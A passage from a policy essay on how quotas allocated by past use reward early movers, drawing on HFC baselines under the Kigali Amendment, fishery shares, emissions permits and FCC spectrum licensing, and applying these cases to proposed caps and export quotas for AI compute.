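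Chinese producers responded much as that calculation predicts. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) described companies hurrying to finish plants before the baseline began, to compete for quotas. Producers told the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times (*配额之争尘埃落定 氟化工产业格局有望重塑*, January 2023) that they had sold at a loss for three years to win quota. In 2020 Juhua, the largest producer of HFC-32, a common air-conditioning gas, sold 46% more HFCs at prices 32% lower, so its revenue from them barely changed. Its profit fell from 899 million yuan to 95 million. By late 2022 HFC-32 cost about 18,000 yuan a tonne to make and sold for 12,000 to 14,000.

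The producers' behaviour at the end of the period is the best evidence of their motive. Yonghe, a smaller producer, stopped making HFC-32 near the end of 2022, saying it had probably sold enough to get the quota it needed. Sanmei, another producer, asked why anyone would keep selling at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer affected quotas. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment concluded that producers had kept supply plentiful in order to raise their quotas.

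The gamble seems to have been profitable. Producing an extra tonne in each of the three years raised a producer's average by one tonne and lost it up to 18,000 yuan in total. Prices rose steadily through 2024 and 2025, according to the China Household Electrical Appliances Association. SunSirs, a commodity data firm, later quoted an export price of 61,000 yuan for HFC-32. If production costs had stayed at 18,000, one tonne of quota would earn 43,000 yuan a year, more than twice the total loss. Export and domestic prices can differ, and producers in 2020 could not have known how high prices would go.

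China stopped companies from adding capacity for five of the main HFCs on 1 January 2022, with a year of the baseline period left, Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* reported. A company without a plant by then had little chance to build up a production record, while Juhua was confident of getting the largest quota.

Across the developing world, HFC production and use both peaked in 2022, the last baseline year, and fell in 2023, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). That is what we would expect if parties inflated their records, but other causes contributed:

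- World HFC use was already growing by 10% to 15% a year in 2016, as air conditioning spread and HFCs replaced older gases.
- The pandemic depressed demand in the baseline years, which explains some of the low prices in China. It would also have reduced use, so it can't explain a rise.
- A switch from the blend R-410A to HFC-32, which has about a third of the warming effect per kilogram, lowers a country's total even if it uses just as much gas.

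The figures for individual countries are mixed. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 98th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) compares use in 2024 with the baseline average. Use was 18% lower in Brazil and 24% lower in Thailand, which could mean that importers had stockpiled. It was 25% higher in Nigeria and hardly changed in Namibia, Uganda and Zambia.

China's baseline left it a lot of room to grow, and gaming is only part of the reason. *Alternative routes to green low carbon refrigerant transformation* (Hu, 2023) gives China's baseline for use as the equivalent of 904 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Its use in 2023 was about 769 million, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*, so it could grow by almost 18% before reaching the limit. Much of that room probably comes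 from the HCFC component of the baseline. Most developing countries got credit for 65% of their HCFC baseline, but by 2020 to 2022 they were using only 41% of it on average.

India and nine other hot countries are still in their baseline period, which ends on 31 December 2026. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change has confirmed that 2024, 2025 and 2026 will count. In 2024 the United Arab Emirates, another of the ten, reported using over 20% more HFCs than India and Brazil combined. This could be because it wants a higher baseline, or because traders are storing gas there for resale. If stocks are the cause, use should drop sharply from 2027.

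### Fishing for a record

Fisheries regulators often divide a catch limit among boats according to their past catch. For Alaskan halibut, owners qualified if they had landed fish in 1988, 1989 or 1990, and their quota shares depended on their best five years from 1984 to 1990. Regulators approved the plan in 1991 and started it in 1995. Someone who bought a boat in 1991 could fish for four years and still get no share. Crew members who had worked through the whole baseline period also got none, because the shares went to owners and leaseholders.

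When boat owners hear that regulators are considering quotas, they have a reason to fish more. The US National Research Council's *Sharing the Fish* (1999) discusses this speculative fishing, and American regulators now often announce a control date, after which catches may not count toward quotas. Speculative fishing is hard to measure. In the halibut fishery, where the season lasted only a few days a year by the early 1990s, boats were already racing to catch fish before it closed, so extra boats might have come for the fish, the quota or both.

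Control dates face more pressure to change as they age. Regulators set a November 2003 control date for Pacific whiting off the west coast, but the quotas did not start until 2011. Owners who had fished heavily between those dates sued, and a judge ordered the fisheries agency to reconsider. The agency kept the old dates, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2016. A boat owner who had bet on a later date would have lost after years of uncertainty.

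### Firms that cut early

Past-use rules penalise anyone who cuts emissions before the baseline period. Suppose two identical factories each emit 100,000 tonnes a year, and each could cut to 60,000 with the same investment. One cuts before the baseline period and the other cuts after it. If free permits cover 80% of baseline emissions, the early cutter gets 48,000 and the late cutter gets 80,000. Once both have cut, the late cutter has 20,000 permits to sell and the early cutter must buy 12,000. At €20 a permit, the early cutter is €640,000 a year worse off than the late one.

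Governments have tried to fix this with early-action credits. In the United States, *Sec. 7651d* of the U.S. Code let the owner of a unit that had cut its sulphur dioxide emission rate by at least 60% since 1980 choose a more generous baseline, provided that both the unit and its utility had low emission rates. According to Joskow and Schmalensee, only one unit benefited, in Iowa, receiving 1,350 extra permits a year. Germany was more generous in the first phase of the EU's carbon market. Plants modernised between 1994 and 2002 could be exempted from the reductions it applied to other plants.

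Credits can also encourage the pollution they are meant to reduce. Under Kyoto, companies in developing countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. Inside Climate News (2021) reported that producers made extra HCFC-22 to have more HFC-23 to destroy.

Benchmarking works better, because it doesn't require officials to identify who acted early. From 2013, the EU's benchmark for clinker was 0.766 permits per tonne. A plant with past output of a million tonnes got 766,000 permits, before general scaling, whatever it emitted. A plant that emitted 900,000 tonnes had to buy 134,000 permits, while one that had already cut its emissions to 750,000 tonnes could sell 16,000.

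Newcomers need a different remedy because they have no output record. The EU set aside 5% of permits for new entrants in the phase that began in 2013. The American scheme holds back 2.8% of permits for an annual auction, which Congress added because independent producers and fast-growing utilities feared that established utilities would refuse to sell. An auction guarantees newcomers a supply but still makes them pay for what older plants got free. Free reserves can also reward dirtier choices. In the EU's first phase, Germany gave new coal plants about twice as many permits per unit of electricity as new gas plants.

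### Does grandfathering buy consent?

The usual defence of grandfathering is that existing polluters can block a law, so governments have to compensate them. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997) note in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* that governments adopting market-based rules nearly always choose free permits for existing polluters over auctions or taxes. Economists dislike this pattern, but polluters' power to block laws would explain it.

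The sulphur dioxide law gives this defence mixed support. States that mined and burned high-sulphur coal had the most to lose, and their allies in Congress blocked acid rain bills for most of the 1980s. The law gave Ohio, Indiana and Illinois 200,000 extra permits a year to share in the first stage, and another 3.5 million to companies that installed scrubbers, which let them keep burning high-sulphur coal. But the high-sulphur states did badly in the second stage. Compared with the average of three simpler formulas that Joskow and Schmalensee tested, West Virginia got about 94,000 fewer permits a year and California got about 62,000 more.

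By then the opponents had lost much of their power to block acid rain legislation. George Bush had replaced Ronald Reagan, who opposed new controls, and a supporter of the legislation had become Senate majority leader. Joskow and Schmalensee simulated votes between the actual allocation and plausible alternatives, and the actual one would have won. Free permits therefore seem to have done more to hold together a broad majority than to win over the states with the most to lose. The simulation assumes that members of Congress cared only about their own state's permits, and Congress never held a real vote on the allocation.

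Even where compensation is necessary, giving everyone free permits is usually far too much. Bovenberg and Goulder (2001), in *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies*, estimated that giving American fossil-fuel producers well under a fifth of carbon permits would protect their profits, because producers can pass much of the cost on to customers. Free permits can also be temporary, as they were for electricity in the EU, which moved to auctions. American utilities' free permits lost their value without any such plan, when court decisions and new regulations caused the sulphur dioxide market to collapse (Schmalensee and Stavins 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*).

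The Kigali negotiators needed the consent of countries that did not yet have much air conditioning. An earlier baseline would have suited countries with long histories of air conditioning, as NRDC's *New Study Shows Pathway to Phasing Down HFCs in India* points out, and would have left India with little room to grow. Later baseline years and the HCFC credit gave developing countries that room, and 173 of the protocol's 198 parties have now ratified the Kigali Amendment. We can't tell how many would have accepted an earlier baseline. The drawback of the later one is that 69 of the 84 national plans approved before June 2026 allow more HFC use in 2029 than the country averaged in 2020 to 2022, by the Environmental Investigation Agency's count.

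## Who would get the compute under proposed caps, permits and export quotas

No government has fixed a baseline period for AI chips. If negotiators capped compute and allocated it by past use, each country's share would depend on who counted the chips and which ones they included.

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, published the most widely quoted figures on where AI computing power is located. Roughly 75% of the computing power in the large clusters it had identified was in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the EU. Those clusters held only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies disclose little about theirs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a newer Epoch AI count that goes by owner instead of location. In that count, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, about 5.5%. Another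 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners, some of whom may be Chinese.

The table divides an invented cap of 20 million chips by the 2025 holdings, by economic output and by population.

| | By holdings | By output | By population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.0 million | 5.2 million | 0.8 million |
| China | 3.0 million | 3.4 million | 3.4 million |
| EU | 1.0 million | 3.6 million | 1.1 million |
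| Everyone else | 1.0 million | 7.8 million | 14.7 million |

The United States would get about 18 times as many chips if they were allocated by holdings rather than by population. China's share would depend on which statistics are used. If the 2025 figures are right, it would do about equally well under all three rules. If the newer count is right, it would get 1.1 million chips by holdings, a third of what it would get under either of the other rules.

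Most proposals for limiting AI restrict what people may do with chips instead of dividing the chips among them. These restrictions still determine who keeps what, but less openly.

### A ban on large training runs

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at everything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that could delay superintelligence for decades.

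The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The commentary on this article instead describes these runs as needing a report but no approval, so negotiators would have to settle the point. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The draft would also require any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. The unit is based on Nvidia's H100, the industry's standard chip in 2023. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of a group small enough to go undeclared couldn't easily train a banned model.

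Under the draft treaty, owners of existing models could keep running them, including the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The draft treats any further training of a model made before the treaty as "post-training", which it limits to 10^23 FLOP a run.

Suppose two identical companies each plan a training run of 10^26 FLOP. One finishes the day before the treaty enters into force, and the other plans to start the day after. The first keeps its model and may refine it. The second can use only a hundredth as much compute and cannot buy an exemption. It can train a larger model only if it works in a field, such as medicine, for which the treaty's technical body allows larger runs.

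Open models and better algorithms could narrow that gap. Many large models have openly released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a newcomer can download one and run it. The gap is therefore mainly between newcomers and the owners of closed models. Better algorithms have cut the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold disadvantage would disappear in a little over four years. But the treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they would otherwise soon make the cap ineffective. The restriction makes sense for safety, but it would also protect the owners of older models from competition.

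The cut-off date is the day the treaty enters into force, which gives developers an incentive to build large models before then. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, can complete about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in six months, or 1,600 times the cap. Ratification could easily take longer than six months. News that the talks were going well would give every developer a reason to start the largest run it could finish in time. Negotiators could remove that reason by also banning the use of large models finished after the talks began, although they would need a way to tell when a model was finished.

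### Chips and votes under the same treaty

Owners would keep their chips too. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, with inspectors monitoring their use. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

The treaty's Executive Council could limit the production of new chips to replacing old ones and "modest expansion for approved applications". The draft has no rule for dividing that production among countries. If every owner replaced its worn-out chips, today's shares would continue for as long as the treaty lasted. A country that started late could still buy chips, since the draft presumes approval for sales between members, but the Council would have restricted the supply. It would have more trouble building its own chip industry, because transfers of chip-making equipment would need the consent of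 every Council member.

The Council would initially have two members, the United States and China, because they lead in AI, and either could block a decision. A third country that signed on the first day would get a seat only if both agreed. Without a seat, it would not have to pay into the regular budget, which only Council members would fund. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to bargain for seats.

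For everyone else, the draft rewards joining but hardly rewards joining early. Members may own and make AI chips under supervision, while sales to outsiders would be denied by default. A country that signed five years late would miss five years of access, then have the same access as if it had signed at the start. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside member countries, which reduces the disadvantage of staying out, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end such rentals if necessary.

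Hidden chips are harder to deal with, and early arrivals have an advantage here too. Because so few companies make advanced chips, inspectors could follow new ones from the factory to the data centre, but Koopmanschap and Barten find that old chips are much harder to trace. Perhaps a million chips have no known owner. Satellites and other methods would reveal most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to conceal them, but inspectors couldn't rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000.

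A government that hid chips before the treaty would therefore have an advantage, because one that began cheating later would struggle to obtain them. Ten thousand hidden chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in just over a day.

### How the height of the cap changes what early builders keep

Three other proposals from 2025 set their own limits: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Koopmanschap and Barten compare them with the MIRI draft. Some proposals also limit speed, in FLOP per second, and the table gives those limits as approximate numbers of H100s.

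| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Bans clusters faster than | Licenses or monitors clusters faster than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

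*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) reports that the largest training runs are approaching 10^27 FLOP. If runs above 10^27 FLOP were banned, a newcomer with a licence could still match them. If runs above 10^24 were banned, it could use at most about a thousandth as much compute. A stricter cap therefore makes an existing model more valuable to the company that has it. Anyone who wants a strict cap for safety reasons has to accept that advantage or restrict the use of existing models as well.

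Unlike a cap on training totals, which would not affect finished runs, a speed limit could apply to clusters built before the rule. Some data centres already exceed 100,000 H100-equivalents. Unless the rule exempted them, their owners would have to split up or slow down equipment they had already paid for. Those companies would probably prefer limits on training totals, or ask for grandfathering if speed limits seemed likely.

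### Free permits for running models

Bornstein and Bedi propose a trading system for inference, meaning the use of a finished model to answer questions and do tasks. They leave training out because they think a cap on it would damage research. Their aims are to cut energy use and help small companies compete. The government would give companies free permits for electrical power according to this formula:

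allowance = FLOP used × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is a standard amount of power per FLOP. The assistance factor is normally 1, but officials could, for example, raise it for companies that use clean energy or lower it for those that abuse a monopoly. Companies could sell spare permits or save them for later years. Companies below a certain size would be exempt.

Suppose two companies are exactly as efficient as the benchmark, but one uses 100 units of compute a year and the other uses 1. If the assistance factor is 1, they get 100 permits and 1 permit, which is exactly what each needs. If both became 20% more efficient than the benchmark, the large company would have 20 permits to sell and the small one would have 0.2. Bornstein and Bedi expect permit sales to help keep efficient start-ups in business, but an equally efficient company 100 times the size would earn 100 times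 as much from them.

Bornstein and Bedi considered giving every company the same number of permits but decided, reasonably, that this would be unfair. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and it would have to turn many of them away if it got no more permits than Harvey, a start-up that makes AI for lawyers. An auction would also let OpenAI serve its users, by buying the permits it needs, but they worry that companies would move abroad to avoid paying.

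Officials would update the allowances as use changed, perhaps through a two-year average like the one in the EU's carbon market. If they used the previous year's figures, a mature company whose use stayed constant would never need to buy a permit, while a newcomer that doubled its use every year would have to buy half of its permits each time. The newcomer's allowance would catch up once it stopped growing.

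Updating also weakens the incentive to use less compute. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, each extra unit of compute benefits a company less than the last and costs it a. Permits add a price of b per unit, which lowers the company's best choice of compute from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), where k describes how quickly errors fall as compute grows. If a, b and k are all 1, the company cuts its use by 29%, from 1 to 0.71.

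That calculation treats the allowance as fixed. If this year's use sets next year's allowance, each unit the company uses earns back a permit a year later. At a discount rate of about 5%, that permit is worth 0.95 today, so the net cost of using one is only 0.05. The company's best choice becomes 1/√1.05, or 0.98, and the cut shrinks to about 2%. A company that was 10% more efficient than the benchmark would use slightly more compute than with no scheme.

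The formula's other problem is that it measures output in FLOP, whereas the EU's benchmarks count finished products. An AI company that learned to answer questions with half the FLOP would lose half its allowance. Yet Bornstein and Bedi admire this kind of progress in DeepSeek, a Chinese company that matched leading models with far less compute. Counting answers or words produced would fit their aim better, if officials could find a fair way to compare a short reply with a long one.

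### Auctioned permits in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a future in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasting group presents this agreement, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The plan caps production of compute and robots.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes a plan in which companies would buy permits to build. The permits "are sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded", and the revenue goes to citizens.

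An auction charges early and late builders the same price, but this one would still reward early building because companies would need permits only for new machines. The scenario puts the price of a robot permit at about $200,000. A company that built 10,000 robots just after the cap began would therefore pay about $2 billion more than a rival that built the same robots just before it. A high expected permit price would encourage companies to build early, even though officials would ignore past use.

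The auctions would also take place inside national caps, which governments would have to negotiate first. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* summarises how the scenario divides the world's compute:

| | Before the deal | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 12% | 45% |

These figures come from a story in which, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, America makes only good choices while other countries behave as they naturally would. A real American government would probably want a lot in return for letting its share fall by more than half.

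Even in the scenario, America keeps some of its old advantage in compute. Each country agrees to put its data centres where its rival could destroy them if the country broke the deal, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. But countries also keep some compute in storage, safe from such attacks, and it is divided between them in the same proportions as compute was before the deal. If the deal collapsed and both sides destroyed each other's data centres, America would go from having about twice as much compute as China to having ten times as much.

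Critics have also asked who would make decisions. Under Plan A, governments ban a training method when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this merely gives powerful countries better information before they use force on one another, whereas countries normally sign agreements to narrow what they will fight over. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a deal with few procedures would be better than no deal.

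Under weighting by power, a country that caught up would gain influence, so the weighting doesn't in itself reward early arrival. But compute is one source of that power, so the countries with the most chips would have the most say over the caps that determine whether others can catch up.

Forethought, an Oxford research organisation, is more worried about how much compute would accumulate. Plan A pauses improvements in AI software while allowing hardware to grow, so the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

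Forethought suggests starting the other way round, with slow progress in software and a ban on new chips and chip factories. Governments could permit more hardware later, but would find it very hard to destroy hardware they had already allowed. However, a ban on new chips would leave early builders with almost all the compute, while Plan A gives latecomers room to grow. Forethought does not count that room as an advantage in China's case, because it fears a stronger China could win the race if the deal failed. I think the trade-off is real either way, because a cap that lets latecomers catch up has to let the total grow or take chips away from someone.

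### American export quotas

The United States already decides who can buy most of the world's advanced chips, because American companies design them. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have given most countries a chip quota.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
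| First | The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No national limit |
| Second | Most other countries, including India, Poland, Israel and the United Arab Emirates | A national quota for 2025 to 2027, plus extra chips for approved companies |
| Third | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo | Officials would normally refuse |

The national quota was 790 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts as 15,840 units, so a second-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its quota.

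Becoming an ally early did not secure a country a place in the first tier. Portugal, Iceland and Luxembourg were founding members of NATO in 1949 but were placed in the second tier, while Sweden, which joined in 2024, was in the first. Washington seems to have considered how far it trusted a country to guard the chips and how much it needed that country's help with export controls, which depends on the country's chip industry as well as its friendship.

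Applying early mattered more within the second tier, because officials would normally approve orders until a country's quota ran out. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s were exempt.

The largest cloud companies had a better route, because an approved American company could put up to 7% of its total computing power in any one second-tier country, outside the national quota. A company with 2 million chips could put 140,000 in India, nearly three times India's basic quota, while a company with 200,000 chips could put 14,000 there. The same percentage let the company that had already built more expand faster abroad.

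The quotas never came into use. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the framework. Since then, access has depended on individual licences and negotiated deals.

Payment has mattered more under this system. In the same month, the United Arab Emirates reached a preliminary deal to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times the country's three-year quota under the framework. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia also promised very large investments in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

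President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the proceeds. The licensing policy that followed in January caps sales of such a chip to China at half of what its maker sells in the United States. So China's supply of these chips depends partly on how much American companies buy, and Chinese companies cannot increase it by building more.

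It's hard to separate the effect of payment from that of loyalty in the Gulf deals. G42 promised to phase out Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, so the company may also have gained by choosing a side early. Nobody has published the terms in enough detail to show whether a similar company that switched sides today would get the same treatment.

### Stockpiling in China

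Chinese companies have repeatedly bought chips and components before American restrictions took effect.

| Restriction | What buyers did beforehand |
|---|---|
| September 2020: chips made for Huawei with American technology | Huawei's inventories rose by 73% during 2019, to 167 billion yuan (about $24 billion) |
| October 2023: Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips | By August, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had reportedly ordered $5 billion of chips, with $1 billion for delivery that year and the rest in 2024 |
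| December 2024: the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | Chinese buyers reportedly provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year |
| April 2025: Nvidia's H20 chip | Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year |

Ordering chips before a restriction did not guarantee delivery. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the April 2025 restriction arrived, but could not ship another $2.5 billion. The American government had also started giving less warning. In both October 2023 and April 2025, it told Nvidia that the new rules applied immediately, which prevented a last-minute rush but did not stop customers from buying in the months before.

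A company has reason to buy chips early even if it expects no quota. Suppose a chip costs $12,000 and loses 30% of its value while it sits unused for a year. Buying it a year early costs $3,600. If a ban then forces the company to pay twice as much for the same computing power elsewhere, the early purchase saves $12,000. Buying early is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a ban is above 30%.

No rule tied future quotas to past purchases, so none of these buyers could enlarge a quota by buying more. The episodes show that chip buyers respond to an expected rule within months and with billions of dollars, but not how many chips companies would buy only to improve their record. Such evidence exists for HFCs, where some Chinese producers stopped selling at a loss when the baseline period was ending. Chip sales fell after each restriction because the law stopped them, so that drop is not evidence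 of buyers' motives.

Ordinary demand also explains some of the purchases. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made many Chinese companies want H20s to run its models. Nvidia's revenue from China grew by about two-thirds in the year to January 2025, while its worldwide revenue more than doubled. Sales of chip-making machines are just as hard to interpret. At ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for these machines, China's share of new machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, shortly before Dutch export rules tightened. But ASML said it was filling old Chinese orders while other customers delayed theirs.

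Stockpiles may have given Chinese companies more time, but sources disagree about how much chips explain those companies' progress. Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese ones and supports tight export controls, calls the controls very successful. It attributes China's nearly competitive models to talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale copying of American models' abilities. Bornstein and Bedi give more credit to efficiency, and think the chip shortage pushed DeepSeek to find more efficient methods. If they are right, counting chips would overstate the advantage of having bought early.

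The stockpiles would matter again if governments ever allocated compute by current holdings. China could claim a larger share for the chips its companies had bought in time, but only by declaring them. Some of China's chips were smuggled in, and their owners would have to choose between keeping them hidden and having them counted.

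## Queues and auctions: radio spectrum and satellite orbits

When a regulator opens a new radio frequency, none of the applicants has a record of using it, so the regulator must choose among them on some other basis. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephones, has tried four methods.

| Method | What an applicant had to do | What the winner paid the government | Average time to award |
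|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearing, from 1927 | Show that it would serve the public better than its rivals | Application fees at most | 720 days |
| Lottery, 1980s | File an acceptable application | Application fees at most | 412 days |
| Pioneer's preference, 1991–1997 | Develop a new technology | At first nothing, later a discounted price | – |
| Auction, from 1994 | Outbid its rivals | Its bid | 233 days |

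The times come from a 1997 report to Congress that RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* summarises.

### Hearings and lotteries

In the early 1920s the Secretary of Commerce gave a licence to every radio station that applied, and courts began to protect whoever had used a frequency first. Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum* cites research suggesting that this was the best rule for its time. The rule ended in 1926, when a court found that the Secretary had no power to restrict licences, and stations began to interfere with one another. Congress then declared the airwaves a public resource. The first applicant still got the licence unless someone else wanted the same one, in which case officials held a hearing to compare the applicants.

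The hearings could not cope with mobile phone licensing. In 1981 the FCC decided to license two cellular networks in each city and reserved one for a company that already ran fixed telephone lines. Half the new spectrum therefore went free to companies that had built an older network early. According to Gregson's *Cellular licenses*, the telephone companies usually had no rival for the reserved licence or settled quickly, and they opened for business first in most cities. The other licence attracted up to eight applicants per city, and some cases stayed in court into the 1990s.

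Applicants competed by filing large amounts of paperwork. One company sent the FCC 240 cartons of binders, and some hearings were reportedly decided by a single extra radio mast. Preparing a case cost several hundred thousand dollars. At $300,000 each, the nearly 200 applications for the 30 largest cities would have cost about $60 million, most of it wasted because each licence could have only one winner.

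Lotteries, which were meant to fix this, removed the advantage of filing first or submitting a longer application, but they still led to wasteful spending because a licence was worth far more than an application cost. If a licence is worth $5 million and an application costs $500, entering pays until there are 10,000 applicants, who have together spent $5 million. The waste is as large as in the race for land described earlier, although nobody has to hurry.

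The FCC received more than 5,100 applications for the first group of cities where everyone knew there would be a lottery, and more than 37,000 for the last group in 1986. It received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences in total, according to *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office. Firms known as application mills copied one completed application for thousands of customers. Applicants also formed coalitions in which the winner kept a majority of the licence and hundreds of others shared the rest.

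Winners included a plumber and a welder who had no intention of building a network. They could sell their licences to someone who did, and some made tens of millions of dollars. The best city licences sold privately for more than $200 per resident, or $200 million for a city of a million people. Rural licences were worth less, and estimates of their value are uncertain. According to RCR Wireless, disappointed applicants from a 1988 lottery claimed in a lawsuit that seven rural licences were worth $148 million, an average of about $21 million each. The FCC auctioned three of the seven in 2002 for a total of $15.9 million.

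### A prize for innovators

The pioneer's preference, which guaranteed a licence to companies that had developed a new technology, is the closest American precedent for rewarding AI developers for being first. In December 1993 the FCC chose three companies and turned down 53 other requests. American Personal Communications got a licence for Washington and Baltimore, Cox for Los Angeles and San Diego, and Omnipoint for New York. Each had to build a network that substantially used the technology that had earned it the preference.

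The licences were originally going to be free, but members of Congress objected because they were so valuable. *FCC Implementation of Spectrum Auctions*, the record of a 1994 House hearing, puts their combined value at $500 million to more than $2 billion. In August 1994 the FCC decided to charge 90% of the market price, and in December Congress lowered this to 85%.

Under the formula, the pioneers paid $13.16 per resident, which was 85% of the average price in the other large markets. Their actual discount was much larger than 15%, because bidders paid far more than average for the biggest cities. The FCC's *Pioneers' Preference Payments for Initial Authorizations in the Broadband Personal Communications Service* (1996) compares each payment with the price of the rival licence for the same area.

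| Area | Pioneer paid | Rival paid at auction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and Baltimore | $102 million | $212 million | 52% |
| Los Angeles and San Diego | $252 million | $494 million | 49% |
| New York | $348 million | $443 million | 22% |

Together the pioneers paid $446 million less than their rivals. They could also pay over five years, at an interest rate below what banks charged. That gap probably overstates their advantage, because removing one of the two licences from each auction must have raised the price of the other.

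Deciding who counted as a pioneer was as contentious as the hearings. Five rejected applicants sued, claiming that improper private contacts had influenced the FCC. Qualcomm, whose technology later spread around the world, argued that it deserved a licence for Miami, and in 1997 an appeals court agreed that the FCC had treated applicants inconsistently. Congress ended the programme later that year, and the FCC then claimed that it no longer had the power to grant the licence. In 2000, after eight years, Qualcomm received a $125 million voucher for future auctions (Gregson 2000, *Qualcomm gets voucher credit from FCC*).

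### What auctions leave in place

The first auction, in July 1994, raised $617 million for ten paging licences. Another, which ended in March 1995, raised $7.7 billion for 99 mobile phone licences. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, by FCC staff members Kwerel and Strack (2001), reports that the FCC had held 32 auctions and raised over $32 billion by early 2001. The FCC offered many licences at once and kept bidding open on all of them until nobody would go higher, so that companies could assemble a network. Applying earlier gave no advantage among those who met the entry deadline, and an application was worthless without money behind it.

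Kwerel and Strack also explain why earlier winners kept their advantage. Phone companies that got their licences free charged customers as much as companies that had paid, because prices depend on what customers will pay, not on what the licence cost. European power companies that received free carbon permits did the same. The FCC could auction only new licences, so companies with free ones did not have to bid to renew them. Congress also exempted from auction the digital channels that existing television broadcasters received.

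Incumbents can also bid more for new licences. Suppose a licence would earn $300 million before the cost of building a network. An established company can reuse its masts and needs to spend only $50 million, while a newcomer needs to spend $200 million. The newcomer will bid up to $100 million, so the established company wins for slightly more than that and keeps almost $150 million. Much of this gain is an ordinary market reward. But if the company first built those masts to use a free licence, part of its advantage comes from the older rule that gave licences away. Auctions of compute permits would favour early builders in the same way.

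In the 1995 auction, three bidders bought 61 of the 99 licences for about $4.9 billion, according to The Virginian-Pilot. They were AT&T, a group of regional telephone companies, and Sprint with three cable companies. The 2008 auction raised $19.6 billion, and two large regional companies won nothing. An analyst quoted in the Worcester Business Journal's *Verizon Wireless, AT&T win big in airwave auction* thought Verizon Wireless and AT&T had pulled further ahead of the other national carriers.

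### Caps, set-asides and credits

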